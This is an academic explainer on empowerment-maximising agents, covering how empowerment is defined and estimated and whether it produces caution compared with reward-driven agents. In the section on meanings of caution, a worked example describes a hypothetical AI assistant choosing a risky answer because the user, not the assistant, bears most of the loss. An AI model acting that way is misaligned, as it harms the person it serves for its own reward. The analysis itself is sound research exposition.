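# Empowerment-maximising agents and their attitude to risk

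## What is empowerment, and what would count as caution?

Empowerment is a measure from information theory of how far an agent's possible actions can determine what it will later perceive. The agent can be an animal, a robot or a program in a simulated maze. Empowerment is high when different actions reliably lead to different perceptions, and zero when every action leads to the same perception. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. Researchers have since built empowerment maximisers, which are agents whose only task is to reach states in which their own empowerment is high. The more familiar agents in reinforcement learning are reward-driven, meaning that they maximise the expected sum of a numerical reward that a designer has specified.

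Danger is not part of the definition of empowerment. Even so, in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), a simulated agent in a world with flowing lava avoids dying, although there is no penalty for death. Whether this counts as caution depends on which disposition the word refers to, since it covers several and an agent can have one without the others.

### Where the idea came from

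A utility function tells an artificial system which situations to prefer, and engineers have to design a new one for nearly every system and task. Living things partly solve this problem through homeostasis, which keeps variables such as body temperature and sugar level steady. The mechanism is general, but the choice of variables had to evolve separately in each lineage. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv therefore wanted a utility function that was universal, meaning one formula for any body in any environment, and also local, meaning that an agent could evaluate it without a long history or a map of the whole world.

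Board games were one source of the idea of empowerment. In Othello, a player's mobility is the number of moves open to them, and having more is an advantage, other things being equal. High status in a group of chimpanzees and money in the bank similarly widen the range of things their holder could do. The idea was summed up in a rule of thumb, "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

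*Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) added an evolutionary argument. An organism can try only a tiny fraction of possible behaviours in its lifetime, one wrong action may kill it, and natural selection gives sparse feedback. A general-purpose guide would help wherever evolution has not yet supplied a specific drive. In one of the paper's examples, a bacterium with more sugar around it survives longer, so it has more places to move to and a better chance to reproduce.

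The best-known illustration of empowerment comes from Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), who ask in *Empowerment* whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would immediately say it is, even with no bottle to open, and without imagining their whole lives with and without the corkscrew. Salge and colleagues think people rely here on a sense of preparedness, and that they rely on the same sense when they prefer being rich to being poor, or free to being imprisoned. Empowerment is their attempt to measure it. They present three larger claims as hypotheses that existing work does not settle: that animals behave as if they maximised empowerment, that evolution increases it, and that it makes a useful general motive for AI.

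### Influence as a communication channel

The formal model is the perception-action loop. At each time step the agent has a sensor reading and picks an action. The action and the present state of the world produce the next state, which produces the next sensor reading. Some versions also give the agent a memory. Klyubin and colleagues treat the route from action to later reading as a communication channel. The action is the input, the later reading is the output, and the world carries the signal between them and may add noise.

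The measure has to capture influence, not just correlation. An agent that opens an umbrella whenever it senses dark clouds will often sense rain afterwards, but the umbrella did not cause the rain. Klyubin and colleagues (2008) therefore ignore how the agent actually tends to act. They compare this to removing the controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains, and they use an independent random source to choose the shell's actions.

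Three quantities then measure the influence. We can illustrate all three using an agent with two buttons, left and right, and one lamp that shines red or green.

Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome before anyone has seen it:

$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s)$$

If red and green are equally likely, the entropy of the lamp is 1 bit. If the lamp is red nine times in ten, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits, and if it is always red the entropy is zero. A lamp with four equally likely colours would have 2 bits.

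Mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty disappears once one knows which button the agent pressed:

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S\mid A)$$

The last term is the uncertainty about the lamp that remains when the button is known. Suppose the agent presses each button half the time, left for red and right for green. With perfect wiring, no uncertainty remains, and the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the lamp shows the matching colour only nine times in ten, it is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the lamp flickers at random regardless of the button, it is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, because the colour varies as much as with perfect wiring but the agent has no control over it. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a high value requires both a diverse set of possible futures (the first term) and a predictable result given the action (the second).

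Mutual information still depends on habit. An agent with perfect wiring that presses left nine times in ten gets only 0.47 bits through. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the best possible mix of inputs:

$$C = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

For the perfect lamp, the best mix is half and half. The capacity is 1 bit however lopsided the agent's actual habits are, because capacity is a property of the wiring. Adding buttons increases capacity only if they do something new. Klyubin and colleagues describe an agent that has no control because its hundred different actions all have the same perceived result.

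### The definition, and a rule for counting

Empowerment is the capacity of this channel from a given starting state. Usually the input is a whole sequence of n actions and the output is the sensor reading at the end of it:

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_0,\dots,a_{n-1})} I(A_0,\dots,A_{n-1};\,S_n \mid s)$$

Here s is the present state of the world, S_n is the sensor reading n steps later, and n is the horizon. In the original version, the agent fixes each action sequence in advance, while newer versions let it react along the way. For small worlds, a standard iterative algorithm finds the maximum.

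In a deterministic world the formula collapses into counting. The action sequence fixes the final reading, so no uncertainty remains once the sequence is known, and H(S_n | A) is zero. What is left to maximise is H(S_n), the entropy of the final reading. Entropy is greatest when all the reachable readings are equally likely. The agent could always bring that about, by setting aside one sequence for each reading and choosing evenly among those. If N distinguishable readings are within reach, then

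$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \log_2 N$$

In their 2005 paper, Klyubin and colleagues consider an agent on an endless square grid that can step in four directions or stay put, and whose sensor reports its position. It can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, which is 5 cells after one step, 13 after two and 61 after five. Its five-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, wherever it stands. They then add a box to the grid. If the box cannot move, it blocks some paths, and the agent's empowerment right beside it drops to 5.86 bits, which corresponds to 58 cells. If the agent can push the box and see where it ends up, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can bring about about 220 different combinations of its own position and the box's. If it can push the box but cannot see it, empowerment returns to 5.93 bits everywhere, because influence that the agent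 cannot perceive adds nothing.

Because of the logarithm, each doubling of N adds one bit, so going from one reachable state to two adds as much as going from fifty to a hundred.

It is easy to confuse having empowerment with using it. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, separate the two with a hiker on a mountain. From the peak many trails lead down. The number of routes the hiker could take belongs to the peak, and Ji and colleagues call this potential empowerment, the quantity in the formula above. Walking down the various trails and actually ending up in different valleys is a matter of the hiker's conduct, and they measure it separately as effective empowerment. An empowerment maximiser in the original sense climbs to the peak and stays there. In their notation it follows the policy (a rule for choosing actions) that solves

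$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathcal{E}(s_t)\Big]$$

where γ is a discount factor that gives less weight to later steps. So there are two maximisations. One runs over imaginary actions, and its purpose is to measure how much the agent could do from a state. The other runs over real actions, and it moves the agent towards states with high values. Where an action can lead to several states, the agent goes by its expected empowerment, the average over those states weighted by their probabilities.

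Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Empowered Agents* that the "behaviour" at the input may be the next action, a sequence of actions or the label of a whole reactive policy, and that papers also differ in how they sample the future state. Every version is still an expected sum of capacities.

### Three meanings of caution

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that helps distinguish the meanings, although its agent is reward-driven. An AI assistant is helping a person whose accumulated satisfaction works like a budget. If it falls to zero, the person ends the conversation. The budget stands at 10 points with one round left, and the assistant has three options. Asking for more detail adds 1 point for certain. A moderate answer adds 10 points with probability 0.9 and removes 20 otherwise.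 An extreme, deeply detailed answer adds 10 points with probability 0.95 and removes 100 otherwise.

Asking for more detail is the only choice that cannot end the conversation. The moderate answer has the highest expected reward, at 7 points, against 4.5 for the extreme answer and 1 for the question. But an agent that maximises the reward it will itself collect picks the extreme answer. Its budget cannot go below zero, so a loss of 20 and a loss of 100 each take only 10 points from it, and the person bears the rest. The agent's own expected reward is therefore 9 for the extreme answer, 8 for the moderate answer and 1 for the question. If there are more rounds to come, ending early would also lose later rewards, which gives the same agent a reason to choose more safely. The agent's attitude to risk comes from the way the conversation can end, although its objective has no risk term. We can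 therefore infer little about how an agent will behave from the absence of such a term, and this applies to empowerment too.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues call an agent risk-averse when it picks the action with the best chance of survival, and they note that this differs from the term's usual meaning in game theory. This mismatch is common enough in the literature that the two ideas need separate names.

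Hazard avoidance means keeping away from states that threaten death or irreversible loss. The extreme case is an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. The agent in the lava world avoids hazards, and so would an assistant that asked for more detail to keep the conversation going. An agent can avoid hazards without disliking uncertainty itself, because it may simply assign zero value to whatever happens after it enters one.

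A risk-averse agent prefers a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average. To test for this without survival affecting the choice, we could give the assistant a budget of 1,000, so that nothing it does in this round can end the conversation. We could then offer it a choice between 7 points for certain and the moderate answer, which also averages 7. It is risk-averse if it prefers the certain 7 and risk-neutral if it has no preference. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) trained agents to choose between an urn with a certain payoff and a risky urn of green and red marbles. Changing a single training parameter shifted the agents from choosing the certain urn most of the time to seeking out risk. The scale matters in any such test. Because bits are logarithmic, an agent that is neutral about gambles in bits is not neutral about gambles in the number of states it can reach.

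Wariness of one's own model concerns the probabilities themselves. The assistant's figure of 5 per cent for a disastrous extreme answer is an estimate, and it might be badly wrong. An agent can be relaxed about known odds and still hold back when it does not trust the odds, and the reverse is also possible. In the urn experiments, this is a separate trait called ambiguity aversion. The agents became averse to ambiguity or drawn to it depending on which rewards they had met in a separate part of their training. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) similarly distinguishes methods that guard against bad luck in a random environment from methods that deal with uncertainty about the model, for instance when an observation is far from anything in the training data.

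This last kind of caution matters in practice for empowerment, because an agent can only compute its empowerment from what it believes its actions will do. Salge and colleagues point out that a poor world model will skew the value. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012), some of the agents start with no knowledge of their surroundings, learn a model from experience and update it in batches. Until the model is good, such an agent chooses its actions using empowerment estimates that may be far off.

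### What an explicit risk term looks like

Researchers who want a reward-driven agent to be cautious usually add the caution explicitly. The ordinary objective is the expected return, $\mathbb{E}[G]$, where $G=\sum_t\gamma^t r_t$ is the discounted sum of rewards. This objective is risk-neutral with respect to $G$ (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) collects the many ways of changing the objective, and three of them cover most of what follows.

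A variance penalty subtracts a charge for spread, with a weight λ that the designer picks:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}[G]$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks only at the bad tail. It is the average loss in the worst share α of cases, say the worst 5 per cent:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u(L)\,du$$

Here L is the loss, and $q_u(L)$ is the loss that outcomes exceed with probability at most u. A designer can minimise the CVaR or cap it. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) combines plain reward maximisation with a cap on the CVaR of a quantity such as a robot's velocity.

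A failure constraint leaves the reward alone and limits the chance of disaster:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[G]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(\text{failure})\le\delta$$

Kushwaha and colleagues explain the usual way to implement this, which is to charge a cost of 1 on entry into a failure state and 0 everywhere else. Ignoring discounting, the expected total cost is then the probability of failure. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly bounds the probability that an accumulated cost exceeds a set limit.

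These terms can conflict, as the assistant's three options show. The table gives the figures for one round with a budget of 10, counting the full losses, not just the part the assistant bears.

| Option | Expected reward | Variance | Average result in the worst 5% of cases | Chance of ending the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 | 0 | gain of 1 | 0% |
| Moderate answer | 7 | 81 | loss of 20 | 10% |
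| Extreme answer | 4.5 | about 575 | loss of 100 | 5% |

With a variance penalty of λ = 0.01 the agent gives the moderate answer, and with λ = 0.1 it asks for more detail. Capping the CVaR at 50 rules out the extreme answer, so the agent gives the moderate one. But limiting the chance of ending the conversation to 7 per cent rules out the moderate answer, and the agent then gives the extreme one, since 4.5 is higher than 1. This happens because the failure constraint depends on how often things go wrong, not on how badly. So even with an explicit risk term, "cautious" has no meaning until someone specifies the term and its threshold.

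Another form, the exponential utility function, is the oldest of the family, but *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) reports that its risk parameter has no direct interpretation in terms of variance and that its values can grow fast enough to cause numerical problems.

None of these terms deals with a model that is wrong. For that there is the robust criterion, which maximises the expected return under the worst model in some set $\mathcal{P}$ that the designer thinks possible:

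$$\max_\pi\,\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_P[G]$$

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this as a separate type from the constrained criteria. If the assistant's designer thinks the chance that the extreme answer is disastrous could be as high as 15 per cent, the robust value of that answer is −6.5 points rather than 4.5, and asking for more detail looks better.

### The question

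The empowerment maximiser's objective is an expected discounted sum, with empowerment in place of reward. Unlike these formulas, it includes no variance term, tail measure, limit on failure or set of rival models. Taken at face value, it describes an agent that is risk-neutral about empowerment, measured in bits, and trusts its model completely.

This account may be incomplete, because three properties of empowerment might each act partly as a risk term. Channel capacity falls when the outcomes of actions become less predictable, whereas an ordinary reward does not fall for that reason alone. Because empowerment is logarithmic, losing an option reduces it more when few options remain. And as Klyubin and colleagues noted in a 2005 footnote about a predator, a dead agent has zero empowerment because all its actions have the same effect. Whether these properties produce caution, and of which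 kind, remains to be derived and tested.

"Empowerment alone" means that the agent maximises empowerment with no added reward or risk term, once someone has chosen the horizon and sensor needed to compute it. The question is whether the resulting policy is cautious in any of three senses. It might avoid absorbing states and the states around them, even when the way past them leads to higher empowerment. It might prefer a guaranteed state to a gamble with the same average, measured either in bits or in the number of reachable states. It might also act differently when its model is uncertain, even though the model's predictions are the same.

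## How does an agent compute its empowerment and act on it?

An empowerment maximiser scores each state, then chooses actions that lead to states with high scores. Scoring is the hard part, because it requires finding the best possible mix of action sequences, which differs from state to state. In a small world with known rules, a standard algorithm finds this mix. Larger worlds need approximations, and some of these are poor enough to change what the agent does. So when an agent looks cautious or reckless, the cause may be either empowerment or the approximation.

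### The exact calculation

The standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. It starts by making all actions equally likely, then repeatedly moves probability towards the actions whose results stand out from the average. For an action a, the amount by which they stand out is

$$d(a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid a)}{p(s')}$$

Here p(s′ | a) is the probability that action a leads to the reading s′, and p(s′) is the probability of s′ under the current mix of actions. The average of d(a) over the mix is the mutual information. In each round the algorithm multiplies each action's probability by $2^{d(a)}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

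Suppose the lamp with perfect wiring from the previous section has a third button that turns it red or green at random. At the start each button has probability 1/3, and red and green are equally likely overall. The left button makes red certain and the right button makes green certain, so each has a d of log₂(1/0.5) = 1. The third button leaves both colours equally likely, so its d is log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0. The algorithm therefore doubles the weights of left and right to 2/3 each and leaves the third at 1/3. Dividing these weights by their sum, 5/3, gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Red and green are still equally likely, so the next round doubles the first two weights again.

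| Round | Left | Right | Random button | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.889 |
| 10 | 0.4998 | 0.4998 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 |

The value climbs towards the capacity of 1 bit, and the algorithm stops once a round changes it by less than some tolerance.

Skipping the rounds and keeping all actions equally likely saves computation but can underestimate empowerment. Jung, Polani and Stone demonstrate this in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, using a world with three states and two actions. From state 2, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other sends it to state 3, which it cannot leave. Over five steps there are 32 action sequences, and all but one of them end in state 3. With equal weights, the mutual information therefore falls as the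 horizon grows, from an effective number of 2 distinguishable outcomes at one step to 1.14 at five. The capacity stays at 2 at every horizon because the algorithm gives half the probability to the single sequence that stays in state 2 and half to all the others together.

The amount of computation grows with the number of action sequences, which is the number of actions raised to the power n. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) still uses Blahut-Arimoto, and notes that the optimisation must be solved separately for each state, without reusing results from neighbouring states. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier Minecraft-like experiment with 12 actions and a horizon of 15, which makes about 15 quadrillion sequences, so the program tried only a random sample. But if a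 large region lies across a narrow bridge, few sequences begin with the exact moves that cross it. A random sample can miss them all, and the agent then undervalues the bridge. The paper instead proposes a tree search that takes more of its samples from sequences whose opening moves have already led to new states.

### From a score to an action

The algorithm returns a score for a state and a distribution over actions, but the distribution is used only to calculate the score, and the agent doesn't choose its actions from it. In state 2 of the three-state world, the capacity-achieving distribution assigns probability 1/2 to entering the absorbing state, state 3, because going there is one of the two distinguishable things the agent can do. An agent that followed this distribution would soon be stuck. An empowerment maximiser compares the states' scores instead. With a horizon of one step,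 state 2 has an empowerment of 1 bit and state 3 has 0 bits, so the agent stays in state 2.

*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) calls the distribution over imaginary actions the "source", to distinguish it from the policy that controls the agent. *Efficient Empowerment* (Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt, 2015) describes two ways of choosing real actions from the scores alone, and researchers mostly use one or the other.

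The greedy rule looks one step ahead and picks the action with the highest expected empowerment:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathcal{E}_n(s')$$

The summed rule is the discounted objective from the previous section. Researchers usually maximise it with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, using empowerment as the reward.

The greedy and summed rules can disagree. Suppose an agent can remain at 3 bits forever, or pass through a state worth 1 bit and then remain at 5. The greedy agent compares 3 with 1 and stays put. With a discount factor of 0.9, the summed values are 30 and 46, so an agent using the summed rule goes through. The two options tie at a discount factor of 0.5. A greedy agent can still pass through a short corridor if its horizon n reaches past the far end, since the corridor's score then includes what lies beyond it. An agent using the summed rule benefits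 from this horizon too, and also looks ahead by adding up the scores of later states.

The choice of rule also affects how the agent treats danger. Suppose an agent at 4 bits has an action that kills it one time in ten and otherwise raises its empowerment to 5 bits for one step before it returns to 4. The greedy agent compares 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 with 4 and takes the risk. With a discount factor of 0.9, the summed rule gives 0.9 × (5 + 36) = 36.9 for the risky action and 40 for staying, so the agent declines. Both rules use the same empowerment values and neither has a risk term, but the summed rule also counts the empowerment the agent would lose at all later steps if it died.

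Simple greedy agents have nonetheless done well. Jung and colleagues tried the rule on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth to build energy. With a three-step horizon and 125 action sequences, the agent swung the pendulum up and kept it balanced. Its path was close to the optimal path that Jung and colleagues computed for an agent with the upright position as an explicit goal.

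However, they left out part of the formula when the agent had to learn its own model. Instead of averaging empowerment over the possible next states, the agent calculated the average next state and took the empowerment of that. They report that this made no difference to their results, which is plausible for a smooth pendulum but may not hold elsewhere. For example, if an action is equally likely to land the agent to the left or right of a pit, the average next state is in the pit, even though the agent never lands there.

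### When the world is continuous

In a continuous world without noise, almost every action leads to a slightly different state, so every state gets the maximum score and the measure is useless. Researchers therefore add noise, which is equivalent to assuming the agent's sensors have limited resolution. Jung and colleagues found that with too little noise all results still count as distinct, and with too much the agent can't tell its actions apart. They chose the amount of noise for each task by trial and error.

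Noise also allows a shortcut. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, set it out in four steps:

1. Work out where the system would go with no action, and how much each small push along the way would change the final state. These sensitivities form a matrix F.
2. Assume that the imaginary actions follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.
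3. Add Gaussian noise to the sensor.
4. Set a limit P on the total power of the actions, roughly their average squared size, and find the best way to spend it.

The last step has a known solution called water-filling. The matrix splits into independent directions, and each has a gain g, which is the squared strength of the effect divided by the variance of the noise. If the agent puts power pᵢ into direction i, then

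$$\mathcal{E}\approx\max_{p_i\ge0,\;\sum_i p_i\le P}\;\frac12\sum_i\log_2(1+g_ip_i),\qquad p_i=\max(L-1/g_i,\,0)$$

L is the level at which the powers add up to P. Allocating power is like pouring P units of water into a tank whose floor has height 1/gᵢ under direction i, so the deepest parts fill first. With gains of 4 and 1, the floor heights are 0.25 and 1. One unit of water rises to a level of 1.125, so the stronger direction gets 0.875, the weaker gets 0.125, and the capacity is 1.17 bits. With half a unit, all the power goes to the stronger direction, and the capacity is 0.79 bits.

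This calculation also explains why empowerment maximisers balance pendulums. In Zhao and colleagues' three-step derivation, the effect of an early push on the later speed is 1 + c when the pendulum is upright and at rest, and 1 − c when it hangs at rest, where c is a positive constant that depends on gravity. Gravity amplifies a push at the top and counteracts it at the bottom, so the agent has more influence at the top.

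The weakness is that F describes only the effects of small pushes around the path the system would take by itself. A ledge that the agent would fall off only after a large push does not affect F. An agent that uses this approximation might therefore fail to avoid a hazard that an exact calculation would detect.

Zhao and colleagues' own method, Latent Gaussian Channel Empowerment (LatentGCE), learns the matrix from experience. Neural networks first translate states and action sequences into an internal code in which the relation between them is roughly linear, and water-filling then gives the score. The method needs no equations describing the world and can work from camera images, but the agent must have tried enough different action sequences in the states that matter.

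### Guessing the action from its result

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, took a different approach. If an agent has a lot of influence, an observer who sees the result should be able to work out which actions produced it. So they train a neural network, the decoder, to guess the action sequence from the starting state and the final state. With q for the decoder's probabilities and ω for the source distribution over action sequences, the mutual information satisfies

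$$I(A;S_n\mid s)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{q(A\mid s,S_n)}{\omega(A\mid s)}\right]$$

The gap between the two sides is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's, a measure of error that is never negative and is zero for a perfect decoder. For the lamp that shows the matching colour nine times in ten, a decoder that gives the matching button a probability of 0.9 gets the correct 0.53 bits. An underconfident decoder that gives it 0.7 gets only 0.36 bits, and an overconfident one that gives it 0.99 gets 0.32.

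In the method known as VIM, training alternates between improving the decoder for the current source and shifting the source towards sequences that the decoder can recognise. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarises the procedure, including a constraint on the source's entropy that keeps it from diverging.

Since the bound is only as good as the decoder, an agent can underrate a state simply because the decoder has had little practice there. It may then stay away from unfamiliar places, and from outside this looks like wariness about its own model. Jung and colleagues built in the opposite tendency. When their agent learns its model as it goes, it adds a bonus to the empowerment of any next state it is unsure about:

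$$\tilde c = c + w\,(\log N - c)$$

Here c is the calculated empowerment, log N is its highest possible value with N action sequences, and w rises from 0 to 1 as the model's uncertainty increases. The formula is meant to make the agent explore, and under maximum uncertainty the agent treats a state as if it offered perfect control. So two agents that both nominally maximise empowerment could take opposite attitudes to the unknown, and neither attitude would come from empowerment itself.

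### Using skills to measure a state

The methods so far mostly score action sequences that the agent fixes in advance. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) instead proposed scoring a set of learned behaviours by how reliably they lead to different end states. *Scaling Empowered Agents*, by Ji and colleagues, builds on this idea and introduces Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE).

A skill here is a policy with a label z, which reacts to what happens while it runs. Effective empowerment is the information that a particular set of skills π carries from the label to a future state S₊:

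$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi,s_0)=I^\pi(Z;S_+\mid s_0)$$

Potential empowerment is the largest value that any set of skills could reach from the same starting state:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0)=\max_\pi\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi,s_0)$$

The future state comes from a random time ahead, with a discount factor that makes later times less likely. The formula doesn't need to search over how often each label comes up, the way Blahut-Arimoto does with actions. Ji and colleagues show in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that all labels can be equally frequent without lowering the maximum, because several labels can stand for the same behaviour.

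The distinction matters because papers use "empowerment" for both quantities. The baselines in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026), for example, mostly estimate an "action empowerment" based on the actions an existing policy took. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* points out that such an on-policy quantity is a lower bound on true empowerment. An agent can also raise this quantity by varying its actions more, without moving to a state where its true empowerment is higher.

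SEE trains a potential policy and a skill policy together. In each episode, the potential policy first moves the agent for 100 steps. The skill policy then runs a randomly drawn skill from the state the agent has reached. Afterwards, a classifier learns to identify the skill from that state and a later one. The skill policy earns reward when the classifier succeeds, which makes the skills easier to tell apart. SEE estimates a state's empowerment as the average value of eight random skills from that state. The potential policy receives this estimate as its reward and follows the summed rule.

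The estimate is at most the effective empowerment of the current skills, which is at most the potential empowerment, so in theory SEE never overestimates a state's empowerment. The proof assumes that the classifier is exact and that the policy improves exactly, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption holds for neural networks. In continuous worlds, the classifier can also learn to tell skills apart by imperceptibly small movements, which raises the estimate even though the agent gains no useful control. SEE adds noise to the classifier's inputs to prevent this, much as Jung and colleagues added noise to the pendulum.

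### How good are the estimates?

In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, LatentGCE, VIM and a later variational method all found that a ball in a box has the most empowerment in the middle. The pendulum is a useful test because a good reference calculation exists for it. LatentGCE and the later variational method produced roughly correct maps of the pendulum's empowerment, but VIM did not, and only LatentGCE consistently learned to balance. Ji and colleagues compared LatentGCE and VIM again, with one run each, and saw the same pattern.

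They then compared SEE with both methods on three larger simulated tasks. In Ant, a four-legged robot shares a walled arena with a ball, and empowerment is counted over all 42 state variables. AntSoccer uses the same robot and arena but counts only the ball's position. In BuilderBench, a robot gripper can move three cubes, and only the cubes' positions count. Training took 500 million steps on each Ant task and 100 million on BuilderBench.

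| Task | SEE | VIM | LatentGCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Walks to the centre of the arena and stays | Barely moves | Barely moves |
| AntSoccer | Walks to the ball; its skills then kick and dribble it in different directions | Unstable and mostly stationary | Sometimes reaches the ball, but kicks it into a corner |
| BuilderBench | Moves in behind the cubes and stays; its skills knock them in different directions | Disturbs the cubes but does not stay near them | Disturbs the cubes but does not stay near them |

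The failure in the corner is particularly clear, since two walls limit where the ball can go next and empowerment should be low there. The comparison is not quite even, though. VIM has no public code and LatentGCE's is incomplete, so Ji and colleagues had to write or adapt the code for both. They ran VIM three times and the others five times. They also gave VIM a horizon of 30 steps, against 100 for LatentGCE, because VIM's training was unstable. VIM's estimates were very large early in training, although the method is supposed to give a lower bound. I take the results as good evidence that SEE works on these tasks and weaker evidence about how well the older methods could do.

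The fourth test was Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft, with 17 actions and 22 achievements such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. The designers limited the empowerment count to the agent's inventory. After a billion steps, SEE reached 7 to 8 achievements per episode without any reward from the game. The best earlier result for a method driven purely by exploration was about 5.5 with the same amount of training. The agent also built shelters and avoided enemies.

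Two details make the Crafter figure harder to interpret. The count covers the whole episode, but the potential policy controls only the first 100 steps. A random skill controls up to 900 more, so most of the playing time goes to skills that use empowerment rather than to the policy that seeks it. The billion steps also exclude the extra simulation used to train the classifier, which adds about 0.9 steps for each one counted.

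More achievements don't necessarily mean a better estimate of empowerment. When Ji and colleagues removed a correction from the skill reward, the agent got more than 9 achievements, but the score was no longer a lower bound on empowerment. On Ant, a more flexible classifier gave a higher empowerment estimate but worse behaviour, with the robot ending up further from the centre. Nobody knows the true value in the large tasks, so we can only check whether the agent goes where it should have control.

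This changes how much weight the older experiments deserve. Many of them used small grid worlds with known rules, where the program could calculate empowerment exactly or count reachable states. If an agent in one of these worlds avoids a hazard, we can attribute this to empowerment together with the chosen horizon, sensor and decision rule. These experiments are the cleanest tests available, but they are weak evidence of whether the same behaviour would appear in a world with thousands of variables.

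Older results that rely on sampling need more care. Jung and colleagues had an agent balance a simulated bicycle, which stayed up from one starting position but fell from its mirror image. With more samples, the agent balanced it from both, so the fall was due to numerical error rather than the agent's objective. Help from the designer can also be easy to miss. Their agent swung a two-jointed gymnast into a handstand, but one of its three actions was a ready-made balancing controller that works only near the handstand.

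The robots that barely moved in the Ant task probably stayed in their starting corner because their empowerment estimates were bad. A robot using SEE had the same 42 variables and walked to the centre, where it could do more. This is the most misleading case because staying in the corner looks like caution.

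## How does an empowerment maximiser differ from an agent that pursues a reward?

An empowerment maximiser and a reward-driven agent can run the same learning algorithm, but the quantities they maximise come from different sources. A designer chooses the reward, and often sets the agent's attitude to risk in doing so without noticing. Empowerment follows from how the world responds to the agent's actions, once someone has fixed the horizon and the sensor.

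### Where the number comes from

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, a discount factor γ and a reward function R. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, call a reward extrinsic when an expert supplies R, such as a game score or the distance to a goal, for a particular task. An empowerment maximiser replaces R with $\mathcal{E}_n(s_t)$, which needs no expert valuation because it is calculated from the actions and transition probabilities already in the model.

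In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) call a reward extrinsic if it depends on neither the agent's policy nor the transition probabilities, and intrinsic if it depends on either. This gives a test for telling the two kinds of agent apart. For example, a robot might be able to go to a workshop, where its gripper can bring about eight different results, or to a storeroom, where it can only drive to one of two corners but earns 10 points. A reward-driven robot goes to the storeroom, while an empowerment maximiser goes to the workshop, which offers 3 bits of empowerment against the storeroom's 1. If the designer moves the points to the workshop, the reward-driven robot goes there instead, and the empowerment maximiser's behaviour doesn't change. If instead the gripper breaks, the workshop's empowerment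 drops to zero and the empowerment maximiser goes to the storeroom, even though the reward function is unchanged.

In a world whose rules never change, each state has a fixed empowerment value. A designer could copy these values into a table and use them as a reward, and an agent pursuing that reward would behave exactly like an empowerment maximiser. So an empowerment maximiser has no attitude to risk that a reward-pursuing agent couldn't also have. The pattern of the values is still distinctive, and it arises without anyone deciding how bad each outcome is.

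Part of the difference lies in the zero point. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't affect what is best for an agent that lives forever, but it can for one that can die. If each step of life scores −1 and death scores 0, an agent with no other source of reward does best by dying at once. If every step of life then gains 2 points, it does best by staying alive. Empowerment is never negative, and it is zero wherever the agent's actions make no difference, including in death, so another step of life never scores worse than death.

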